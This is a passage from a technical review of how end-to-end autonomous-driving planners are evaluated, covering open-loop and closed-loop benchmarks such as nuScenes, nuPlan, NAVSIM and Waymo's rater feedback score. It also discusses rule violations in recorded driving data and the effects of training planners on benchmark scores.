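AD-MLP had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, 0.19% compared with 0.14%. According to Zhai and colleagues, that is a difference of two or three scenes out of 4,819. The collision check, which divided the road into half-metre squares, also wrongly counted about 2% of the human drivers' own trajectories as collisions. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and present its score as evidence against the test.

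In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the vehicle's past positions from the input, because a human driver had produced them and a planner on the road would not have a human's driving to work from. They also added a check for trajectories that cross the kerb. The figures below are averages over one, two and three seconds.

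| Planner | Displacement error | Trajectories crossing the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Small network, car's own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras without own motion | 1.03 m | 1.93% |

The last planner has the worst displacement error of the five, worse even than continuing straight. But it is second best on kerb crossings, where continuing straight is by far the worst. Some of the marked kerbs are low enough to drive over, so a crossing is not always a fault, but it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the first planner.

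Li and colleagues also blanked out every camera image VAD received. The model could no longer detect anything, but its planned trajectories hardly got worse. When they set the speed reading to 100 m/s, the trajectories became absurd. The planner had learned to rely on its speed because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right.

These planners are now old, but the cause remains. *RedLight-VLA* points out that most moments in a driving log still show steady lane keeping, and that a trajectory does not identify the traffic light or stop line that determined it. If a recorded car slows down at a junction, the reason could equally be a red light, a pedestrian or a queue. *RedLight-VLA* therefore trains the planner to report the state of the light and the stop line as well as to copy the path, which brings back some of the predicates that imitation was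 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

All of these nuScenes results come from open-loop tests, which never execute the planned trajectory. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares open-loop and closed-loop results on nuPlan, a benchmark that combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. The open-loop score measures errors in position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, speed limits and comfort in 15-second simulations. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

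| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others replay recordings | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula more than 20 years old. A car using it follows the centre of its lane and accelerates unless it is near its target speed or close to the vehicle ahead. PlanCNN is a learned planner. PDM-Open is a small network that receives the lane's centre line and the car's own motion but no information about other road users.

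The open-loop ranking of these three is the reverse of their closed-loop ranking. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score although it drove safely. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in simulation its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

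PDM-Closed tries 15 variants of IDM with different speeds and sideways positions, simulates each one and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to the positions more than two seconds ahead, to make the plan more like a human's. The simulator steers by the first two seconds of each plan and then receives a new one, so the car never drives the corrected part. The correction doubles the open-loop score without changing the driving. PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which counted both open-loop and closed-loop scores.

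*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar formula controls the reacting traffic. That advantage can't explain much of IDM's lead over PDM-Open, since IDM scores 76 even when the other vehicles replay their recordings. There is more reason for caution about PDM-Closed's scores of 92 and 93, because it chooses among candidates with a scoring function that closely resembles the one used in the test.

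The last row poses the biggest problem for a dataset-based specification. The human path scores 100 in open loop by definition, but only 80 when the other vehicles react, probably because the simulated drivers do not leave the gaps that the real ones left. A recorded path that suited the surrounding traffic may be a poor choice once the other drivers behave differently.

### The tests in use now

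Researchers have since come to rely less on displacement error. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores like this one as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure how errors accumulate, how the vehicle interacts with other road users or whether it recovers from a mistake. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners is now Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated routes, each built around one unusual situation. Researchers also use NAVSIM, which simulates short drives in recorded scenes and scores them on safety and progress.

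A developer can still use displacement error to decide whether a larger version of the same planner is worth training, but not to choose between two designs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites Waymo's finding that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fall as developers add data and computing power. The relationship does not hold between families.

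Harder recordings also help, because part of the problem with the nuScenes results was that the driving was too easy. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested AD-MLP on more varied driving than nuScenes contains. AD-MLP had the largest displacement error of the planners tested and a closed-loop success rate of only 1%, so both kinds of test ranked it last.

Recorded driving also influences closed-loop tests, which have their own weaknesses. Many of these tests share comfort limits derived from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and *Comfortably Stuck* questions whether those limits still measure comfort in another simulator. Results also depend on the simulated traffic. In tests with *SinD 2.0*, a hand-written planner called RiskIDM collided in 3.0% of ordinary scenes when other road users replayed their recorded movements, and in 29.6% when nearby road users reacted. The second test was also harder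 in other ways.

### Do the recorded drivers obey the law?

Better tests do not show whether the people in the recordings drove well. Kurenkov and colleagues checked four datasets against fixed thresholds, some from German law. The table gives the share of all recorded road users who crossed each threshold. Where a dataset has a training portion, the share is calculated from that portion.

| Threshold | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
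|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |
| Time to collision below 2 s | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Less than 1.5 m from a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Less than 1.5 m sideways from a cyclist | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Any distance over a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |

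Most of these rates are low, but they are hard to interpret. Hardly any ordinary driver brakes at more than 6 m/s², so the 9.57% and 11.66% are probably mostly measurement noise. DeepUrban, which was recorded by drones, contains no braking this hard. In the Lyft data, some vehicles appear to travel at nearly 100 m/s, and some appear to be more than three metres over a solid line, probably because the software misjudged their size or direction. The speed threshold ignores the posted limit, so a driver doing 60 km/h on a road with a higher limit counts as speeding, while one doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone does not.

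The cyclist figures understate the problem, because most drivers in a recording never come near a bicycle. In every dataset except Lyft, at least a quarter of the measured sideways distances to cyclists were below 1.5 metres. Not all of these were overtakes, to which the German rule applies, but they suggest that close passes are common when there is a cyclist to pass.

In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured how far drivers in Waymo's motion dataset departed from traffic rules. Under the three-second rule, drivers should stay at least three seconds' travel behind the vehicle ahead, and a driver who keeps 80% of that distance scores 0.8. The average score was 0.867, and just over half of the drivers kept the full distance throughout. The speed score is the limit divided by the driver's speed, capped at 1. It averaged 0.967, and more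 than 60% of drivers stayed within the limit. Almost nobody scored below 0.75, which by this formula means driving more than a third above the limit (Bogdoll and colleagues mistakenly say a quarter).

In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote China's national traffic rules in temporal logic and applied them to drone recordings of congested motorways (AD4CHE) and to recordings of an intersection with traffic lights (SIND).

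| Rule | Threshold | Origin of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed | 60 to 120 km/h; at least 110 in the far-left lane where there are three or more | Law |
| Following distance | 100 m above 100 km/h, otherwise 50 m | Law |
| Changing lanes without affecting others | 14 m, and 2.3 s to a collision | Recorded drivers |
| Not driving on a lane line | 6 s at most | Recorded drivers |
| Overtaking | On the left; both lane changes must meet the limits above | Both |
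| Traffic lights | No crossing the stop line on yellow or red | Law |

On the motorway, drivers often broke the speed and distance rules, but they broke the rules on overtaking and changing lanes less often. One driver was travelling at 70 km/h, 8 metres behind the next car, where the law requires 50 metres. Another was doing 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 110 km/h. Nobody could have obeyed either rule in a traffic jam. Drivers did better on lane changes partly because of how Yu and colleagues set the six-second limit. They chose it because 99.92% of the recorded lane changes took less time.

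Many drivers at the intersection left the "virtual lane" that the software drew through it, mainly because the lane was an exact arc with no tolerance. Yu and colleagues report that all the traffic-light violations were on yellow, which they connect with China's severe penalties for running a red light. But one of their examples from the same recording is a car that crossed the line on red.

*SinD 2.0* reports much higher violation rates. The red-light rate for motor vehicles was 18.06% at the worst of its six intersections and 14.04% at another. At four of the six, more than a fifth of motor vehicles crossed a solid line on the approach. In Tianjin, 41.71% of bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles ran a red light. Pedestrians there walked 57.70% of their distance outside the crosswalks, compared with 8.94% in Changchun.

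Software produced these labels from maps, signal timings and vehicle tracks, and the researchers have not yet checked a large sample by hand. Some of the red-light violations may also be lawful, because Chinese law lets drivers turn right on red if they do not obstruct anyone, and the published description of the label includes no exception for such turns. Even so, the differences between sites are large enough that a planner trained on one of these intersections would learn to drive differently from a planner trained on another.

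### Copied breaches and rejected driving

A planner trained to copy recorded driving also learns to copy the traffic violations in it. Suppose the human driver is 20 metres from a stop line at 12 m/s and runs the red light. Three seconds later, a plan that brakes evenly to stop at the line is about 16 metres behind the human, while a plan that runs the light as the human did has no error. Training on this scene therefore pushes the planner towards running the light. The effect may be small if there are only a few such scenes among thousands, but it could be large at an intersection where one driver in six runs the light.

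Using written rules to filter out bad examples, as Kurenkov and colleagues suggest, works well for impossible speeds and running red lights, but badly for rules that ordinary drivers routinely break. Nearly two thirds of the highD vehicles broke at least one of Maierhofer's motorway rules, so a strict filter would discard most of that dataset. A filter that enforced the 50-metre gap would leave a planner almost no examples of driving in a Chinese traffic jam. Strict filtering would also remove drivers who crossed a solid line to avoid something in the road, which a planner needs to learn to do.

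The same strict rules would make a vehicle on the road reject plans that nobody around it would consider wrong. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that developers need to know how far people depart from each rule, because fixed rules alone make a vehicle inflexible. Recordings can provide that information, but they don't show which departures are acceptable, since a habit may be common because it is harmless or because the police seldom enforce the rule.

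One way around this is to collect examples of driving that people reject as well as examples to copy. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses drives in which a human took over from the software. It treats the six seconds before each takeover as driving to avoid, and uninterrupted automated driving and the human's driving after a takeover as examples to match. Because the human's corrections are also imperfect, it does not rely on imitation alone. The method depends on someone noticing the problem, and a person who habitually follows too closely is unlikely to take over from a car that does the same.

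### Rating several trajectories

Waymo has addressed the single-reference problem by asking people to rate several trajectories for the same scene. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 driving segments chosen because they are rare. In one trial of the selection method, software searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and kept 0.1%, which people then narrowed to about 0.03%. The dataset's scenes include roadworks, animals, debris, flooded roads, cyclists losing control and people in uniform directing traffic.

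Rare scenes should be tested separately because good results in ordinary traffic may not carry over to them. In *SinD 2.0*, RiskIDM collided in 3.0% of ordinary scenes but in 63.4% of scenes where one road user hid another from view.

For each of Waymo's scenes, a labeller finds the moment when the vehicle has to make a decision. An existing model generates up to 64 trajectories, and software reduces them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The labeller then selects three, at least one of which must be appropriate. Each of the three starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

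These deductions form a weighted sum, like the scores for overtaking the cyclist. A trajectory loses as many points for breaking a traffic law as for being unsafe, and as many for two minor faults as for one major fault. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory, but under the standard deductions a trajectory with a single safety fault would score 8.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) then compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones. Each rated trajectory has a "trust region" around its position at 3 and 5 seconds. At 11 m/s or more, the region extends 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At lower speeds it shrinks, to half that size below 1.4 m/s. Inside the region, the plan gets the full rating s. Outside, the rating decays:

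```
score = s · 0.1^( max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1 )
```

Here Δ is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory, lengthways or sideways, and τ is the size of the region in that direction. The software takes the highest score from the three rated trajectories, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

For the two plans in the first example, suppose raters gave the human's path at 12 m/s a 10 and the other two rated trajectories are far away. After 5 seconds, the slower plan is 10 metres behind the human and the other is still 1.5 metres to the side.

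| | Score at 3 s | Score at 5 s | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower plan | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4 (raised from 3.6) |
| Plan into the kerb | 3.2 | 10 | 6.6 |

The plan into the kerb still wins. The score improves on displacement error only if the raters assessed a trajectory similar to the plan. If one of the other trajectories was the slower one and received a 9, the slower plan also gets a 9. If one was the trajectory into the kerb and received a 2, nothing changes, because the software takes the highest score. *NTR* (2026), which uses RFS as its main measure on this dataset, describes a slightly different rule that uses the rating of the closest trajectory and would lower the plan into the kerb to 4. This rule is better because, under the software's rule, low marks have no effect on a plan that also lies near a good trajectory.

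### What the ratings show

Displacement error only roughly predicted RFS in the 19 submissions that Xu and colleagues compared. WayNet had one of the smallest errors, 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most. HMVLM had a larger error than many others but one of the highest scores. These results don't show which measure better predicts safe driving.

To validate RFS, Xu and colleagues checked whether it rose after changes they expected to improve a planner. Training on rare scenes, adding cameras and sampling several answers raised it from 7.14 to 7.39 in three small steps. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because it relies on their expectations rather than on how the planners drove.

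Poutine, the best planner in their comparison, scored 7.99, and AutoVLA scored 7.56. Poutine's developers used RFS itself as the reward in the last stage of training, while AutoVLA's used displacement error. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's larger gain to this choice. But a planner trained on a score should do well on that score, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such training can overfit to a metric's thresholds. The survey adds that ratings depend on the raters' instructions and on how testers present the scene.

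*Poutine* (2025) reports that the recorded trajectories score only 8.13 out of 10, and that an earlier version of its planner, without the final training stage, scored 8.12. The similar scores do not mean that the planner drives as well as the people in the recordings. A trajectory can score below 10 because the raters disliked the driving or because it was not close to any of their three trajectories. The dataset also mixes manual and automated driving, so some of the recordings come from Waymo's own software and "human reference" is not quite accurate.

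### What rare scenes leave out

RFS is still an open-loop score, which Xu and colleagues chose because realistic simulation of camera images takes too much computing power. A planner that swerves correctly around a falling scooter gets full marks even if it would then lose control or fail to return to its lane. Raters also see how other road users moved afterward, which the vehicle could not have known, and those road users do not react to the trajectory being rated.

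Because the minimum score is 4, the score does not distinguish a poor plan from a disastrous one. A plan that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left gets 4. A plan that drives into a crowd would also get 4 if it was far enough from the rated trajectories, and so would a sensible plan that resembled none of them. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the raters had assessed staying in the lane and changing lanes, and a fast plan between the two received the minimum because nobody had rated a trajectory in that region.

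An event that happens once in 10 million miles would probably be missing from a set of logs the size of the one in Waymo's trial. The software that selects scenes finds rare ones mostly by applying written criteria to objects it has already detected and tracked, so it is more likely to miss scenes where the detectors made errors. Manual selection and language-model searches reduce this problem, but someone still has to think of what to look for.

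Labellers chose the rated trajectories from an existing model's proposals, and every scene must have at least one that scores above 6. A scene so unfamiliar that the model proposed nothing acceptable could not have met this requirement.

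## The NAVSIM score, in which a human reference corrects the rules

Displacement error penalizes any departure from the human's path, and a strict rule penalizes every breach. NAVSIM, a benchmark for comparing end-to-end planners, is designed to avoid both problems by combining written rules with a recorded human drive. The rules produce the score, while the human drive determines which scenes are in the test and, since the second version came out in 2025, which breaches count.

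### Four seconds of simulated driving

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, takes its scenes from 120 hours of the nuPlan recordings. In each scene, the planner receives camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The command comes from the map, which closes a loophole in the nuScenes tests, where it came from what the human did next. The planner returns one four-second trajectory. A simulated car then tries to follow it, correcting its steering and acceleration ten times a second, while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

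This puts the test between open loop and closed loop, because the simulated car drives the plan but the planner never replans from where the car ends up.

The first version's score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), borrows its method from PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner that did best in the closed-loop nuPlan tests:

```
PDMS = no_collision × drivable_area
       × (5·progress + 5·time_to_collision + 2·comfort) / 12
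```

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- No collision is 0 if the car causes a crash with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some crashes don't count, such as those that happen while the car is stationary.
- Drivable area is 0 if the car leaves the road surface.
- Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a share of an estimate from PDM-Closed of how far a car could safely get.
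- Time to collision is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle by holding its speed and heading.
- Comfort is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of 0.8, everything else perfect | 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.92 |
| Leaves the drivable area, everything else perfect | 1 × 0 × (5 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0 |
| Full progress with a near miss | 1 × 1 × (5 + 0 + 2)/12 | 0.58 |
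| No progress, everything else perfect | 1 × 1 × (0 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.58 |

Within a scene, the two multiplied terms work much like rules at the top of a rulebook, since no amount of progress makes up for leaving the road. But the benchmark averages the score over 12,146 test scenes, so progress in some scenes can make up for crashes in others. A planner that raised its progress from 0.8 to 0.9 everywhere could crash into other road users in about 530 scenes and keep the same average.

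### The human driver's score

NAVSIM excludes easy scenes, in which a car that held its speed and heading would score above 0.8, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. The second filter removes scenes with faulty labels, such as a badly placed box that makes the human appear to hit something. It also removes scenes in which the human drove badly or broke a rule for a good reason. Scenes with a good reason to break a rule are among those in which a rule-based specification most needs testing.

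On the remaining test scenes, the human drivers average 94.8 out of 100. They score 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort. They lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.5. Putting these averages into the formula gives (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2 × 0.999)/12 = 0.948, which matches their total. The same calculation for PDM-Closed gives 88.3, but its published score is 89.1. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains that the two differ because the benchmark multiplies the terms in each scene before averaging.

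Planners have caught up with the human drivers on this score. In 2024, planners with cameras scored about 84, while a network given only the car's own motion and command scored 65.6, so planning without seeing the surroundings no longer worked as well as it had on nuScenes. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for DrivoR, a camera-based planner trained with 134,000 additional simulated examples. A comparison in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) gives 94.8 for DriveZero, which learned without human demonstrations.

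DriveZero and the human drivers get the same score but drive differently. DriveZero averages 99.0 for collisions, 99.2 for drivable area and 93.1 for progress. A crash removes half or all of the collision term, so DriveZero caused a crash in roughly 1% to 2% of the scenes, while the humans caused none. It offset the lost points by making more progress than the humans. The progress term penalizes the humans for making less progress, although some may have been slower because they were being careful.

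### The second version and its filter

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the score to cover rules that the first version ignored:

```
EPDMS = no_collision × drivable_area × direction × traffic_lights
        × (5·progress + 5·time_to_collision + 2·lane_keeping
           + 2·history_comfort + 2·extended_comfort) / 16
```

The direction term penalises driving against traffic and can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The traffic-light term is 0 if the car runs a red light. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the lane-keeping term is 0 if the car stays too far from the lane's centre line for too long, except at intersections, where the marked centre lines may be unreliable. The history term checks that the plan continues the car's previous motion smoothly, and the extended term checks that successive plans agree with each other.

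More rules mean more scenes in which a sensible driver breaks one. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter, which changes each term before the formula combines them:

```
filtered term = 1                    if the human driver scored 0 on it
                the planner's score  otherwise
```

Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. The human driver uses the oncoming lane to pass it and scores 0 for direction. One planner proposes the same manoeuvre, and another stops behind the van after covering half the available distance. Both plans are otherwise perfect.

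| Plan | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the van as the human did | 0 | 1 |
| Stop behind the van | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without the filter, the benchmark would give a higher score to a car that waits behind a parked van than to one that drives around it. An engineer could instead write an exception for parked vehicles, but would then need others for obstacles such as fallen branches and roadworks. The filter doesn't need a list of exceptions because the human driver has already decided that this scene was one.

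This correction assumes that either the human was right to break the rule or the label was wrong, and that any planner that breaks the same rule in the same scene is justified for the same reason. The software never checks the second assumption, so a third plan that passed the van and stayed in the oncoming lane would also get full marks for direction. Even if it lost the lane-keeping points, it would score 0.88, more than the car that stopped.

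The filter can also be too strict, because it applies only when the human scores exactly 0. If the human's excursion into the oncoming lane is short enough to score 0.5, the filter does nothing, and a planner that makes the same excursion loses half its points.

### When the human was wrong

Human drivers also run red lights for no good reason, as recordings of Chinese intersections show. When the recorded driver does this, the filter gives every planner the full traffic-light score. A planner that runs the light without endangering anyone then scores at least as well as one that stops, because stopping can only reduce progress. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could overlook important failures, since human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety".

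One could limit the damage by forgiving only breaches that resemble the human's in location and duration, or by having people review the scenes in which the human scored 0. Either would take more work than the current filter, but the review would be needed only once per dataset.

The filter also relies on the software scoring the human correctly. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that with one documented set of software versions, a numerical fault sent the simulated cars kilometres off course. The simulator processes the human's recorded path in the same way as the planner's, so the human also appeared to leave the road in almost every scene, and the filter cancelled the planners' failures.

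To show the effect, Wei and colleagues used a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users.

| Driver | Score with the fault | Score with a different calculation of the car's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Blind planner | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Human recording | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The numerical fault was the direct cause. On 450 scenes, replacing the faulty calculation put the blind planner back in last place, even with the filter on. But without the filter, cars that landed kilometres from the road would have scored 0 for leaving it, and someone would probably have noticed the fault sooner. Wei and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such scores also report how often the filter overrode a failure and how a blind planner scores.

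A separate correction to the filter makes older results hard to compare with newer ones. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the correction with an asterisk. Cao and colleagues advise developers to submit to the official leaderboard instead of publishing scores they calculate themselves, partly because a different version of a standard numerical library can change the result.

### When there is no human recording

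The second version also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would have seen from other positions. These positions are up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at five-metre steps ahead and behind. The planner plans again from about 12 of these positions per scene, and the results count for more when the starting point is closer to where its first plan ended. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages.

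Nobody drove from these positions, so there is no human trajectory to compare with. *WA-JEPA* (2026) confirms that the filter does not apply to them. If one of the synthetic scenes starts behind the parked van, passing it through the oncoming lane scores 0, even though the same manoeuvre can go unpenalised in the first stage. Waiting therefore scores higher again.

Recorded driving can supply exceptions to the rules only for scenes that someone has driven through. When a vehicle has drifted off the human's path or met something new, the rules apply without correction.

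Scores on the two-stage test are much lower. On the March 2026 leaderboard, PDM-Closed led with 56.6 and DrivoR followed with 54.5. PDM-Closed was helped by exact knowledge of every vehicle's position. DrivoR's lane-keeping score fell from 94.8 in the recorded scenes to 56.0 in the synthetic ones. Cao and colleagues attribute such drops to the planners' sensitivity to unfamiliar positions. The missing filter may also contribute, and so may starting the car well away from the human's line in some synthetic scenes.

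### Do high scores carry over to closed-loop driving?

Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Displacement error, which measures distance from the human path, had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. This is good evidence that the score ranks planners far better than displacement error does.

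The figure probably makes the score look a little better than it is. Cao and colleagues chose the ways of weighting the synthetic scenes and combining the stages that gave the highest correlations. The two scores also share much of their design, since the first version of NAVSIM's score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score. And the comparison left out three of the new terms (traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort) because nuPlan's closed-loop test doesn't support them.

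*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) ran five planners on both NAVSIM and a different simulator, Bench2Drive, and they finished in the same order on each. Five planners can finish in 120 different orders, so the match is unlikely to be chance, but the sample is small and is weak evidence about how planners with nearly equal scores would rank. The top two were only 0.37 points apart on NAVSIM without camera input. None of these studies compares the score with driving on real roads.

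### Training on the score

The planners in these comparisons mostly learned from something other than the score, but many developers now use the score as a reward in training. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects behaviour that the score does not measure.

They began with the direction of travel, which the first version's software computes but gives no weight. They took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into an oncoming lane, keeping the speed the same. In 42 matched pairs, the wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. The scores of the wrong-way and lawful plans differed by 0.00002 on average.

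Training can move planners into this gap. The table compares planners trained by imitation with versions further trained by reward. For DiffusionDrive, it compares two released versions, which may also differ in other ways.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
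| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 |

After training on the score, ReCogDrive-2B and DiffusionDrive scored higher but drove against the traffic more often and kept to their lanes less well. NoRD improved on every measure, but it started from a much lower score and so had more ordinary faults to correct. Training on the score therefore need not worsen behaviour that the score does not measure, but the risk seems greater for planners that are already good.

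Adding the missing rule helps. Zhu and colleagues examined a method that searches for high-scoring trajectories and found that direction compliance fell under the first version's score and rose slightly under the second's. But a rule in the formula can still have little effect. Planners failed the comfort limits in only 0.14% of the NAVSIM evaluations, so almost any motion gets full marks for comfort. The simulated car also smooths out a shaky plan before the software scores it. Removing 70% or more of the wobble from DiffusionDrive's plans changed its average score by less than 0.01.

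A real vehicle might follow a shaky plan differently. In closed-loop tests, Zhu and colleagues found that gains from training could turn into losses when the simulator changed how it executed the plans, for example by moving the car exactly along the planned path instead of having a controller follow it.

### Training on the rules directly

Developers can also put the rules into training without using a benchmark's score. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, did this with Diffusion Planner, a network that learned from recorded driving to turn random noise into a trajectory step by step. They trained it further to minimise:

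```
loss = error in reproducing recorded trajectories + 0.004 · Σ wᵢ·Jᵢ
```

Each J is a violation score for one of six rules and grows roughly with the square of the breach. The weights w are 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for progress, 0.5 for physical feasibility, and 0.8 each for lane boundaries, the speed limit and comfort. The collision rule requires a gap of 0.5 + 0.8c + c²/8 metres, where c is the closing speed in m/s. At 5 m/s, the gap is about 7.6 metres.

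This loss combines recorded driving and traffic rules differently from NAVSIM's filter. If a recorded driver crossed a lane boundary, the first part of the loss pushes the planner to copy the crossing, while the lane rule pushes it to stay in the lane. The weights determine which has more effect, whereas NAVSIM's filter drops the rule whenever the human driver broke it.

In closed-loop nuPlan tests with reacting traffic, the results were mixed.

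| Test set | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General validation set | 82.7 → 81.4 | 93.0 → 94.0 | 96.6 → 94.9 |
| Random scenes | 82.8 → 84.5 | 94.1 → 96.4 | 97.7 → 96.9 |
| Hard scenes | 68.9 → 70.6 | 87.0 → 92.1 | 92.7 → 90.1 |

The planner became safer but made less progress on all three sets. On the general set, the lost progress outweighed the safety gain. The largest safety gain came in the hard scenes, which fits Ye and colleagues' argument that rules help most where there are few good examples to imitate.

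The score also depends on how the rules are applied. On the hard scenes, further training without the rules gave an overall score of 69.2, so most of the improvement to 70.6 comes from the rules. Training with the rules but without bringing the six violation scores to a similar scale gave 67.8, which is worse than the original planner. Applying only the collision rule, and only while the planner was generating a trajectory, gave 59.9.

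Ye and colleagues note that their fixed weights cannot adapt to the scene. The list of rules is also fixed and omits traffic lights, so the planner's only guidance on red lights is still what the recorded drivers did.

### The same trajectory in a larger vehicle

Both versions of the NAVSIM score assume that the car driving a trajectory is a Pacifica minivan. *FeaXDrive2* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by changing only the size of the car's body in a planner's trajectories for the 12,146 test scenes, keeping the rear axle's path and the car's motion the same.

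| Vehicle body | Width | Length | Scenes with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.08 m | 4.34 m | 1.03% |
| Pacifica | 2.30 m | 5.18 m | 1.60% |
| Large | 2.47 m | 6.70 m | 2.97% |

The large body is 18 centimetres wider and about a metre and a half longer than the Pacifica, and it touched something in 86% more scenes. It also newly failed the drivable-area check in 471 scenes and the time-to-collision check in 366, usually without touching anything. A long vehicle's corners swing wide in a turn even when its rear axle follows a safe line.

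The experiment shows that a trajectory can be judged safe only for a particular vehicle body, so a developer who moves a planner from a car to a van cannot rely on the old test results. It does not show whether the planner could plan for a larger vehicle, because the planner had produced these trajectories for the Pacifica.

Leng and colleagues then gave their planner the positions of the vehicle's corners and trained it further on risky scenes. At-fault collisions fell by more than a third, from 181 scenes to 115, while the first-version score rose from 87.0 to 88.8. Avoiding a crash in 66 of 12,146 scenes can add at most about half a point, so most of the rise must have come from elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the total score could miss a large change in the number of crashes.

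A larger vehicle body would also affect the human filter. The recorded drivers steered a minivan, and if testers put a larger van's outline on their paths, it would cross kerbs in some scenes. The filter would count this as a human breach and stop penalising every planner for leaving the road in those scenes. A person driving the larger van would have taken the turn wider, but the dataset contains no such drive.

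## Tests with unfamiliar obstacles and signs

Recordings, even of the rare scenes that Waymo asked people to rate, can test a planner only in situations that someone has driven through. In a simulator, researchers can put a crashed car in the lane, move a traffic cone or post a new sign, and see how the planned trajectory changes. These experiments measure generalisation, or how well a planner handles scenes unlike those its rules or training data covered.

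### Eighty altered scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, doubted that PDM-Closed's high nuPlan score meant much, because the planner cannot change lanes. They first looked for hard scenes in nuPlan itself and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of these, the simulation was at fault. For example, it started the car off the road or too close to an obstacle, or let a simulated driver run a red light. In another 13, the planner made a basic error in an ordinary scene, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

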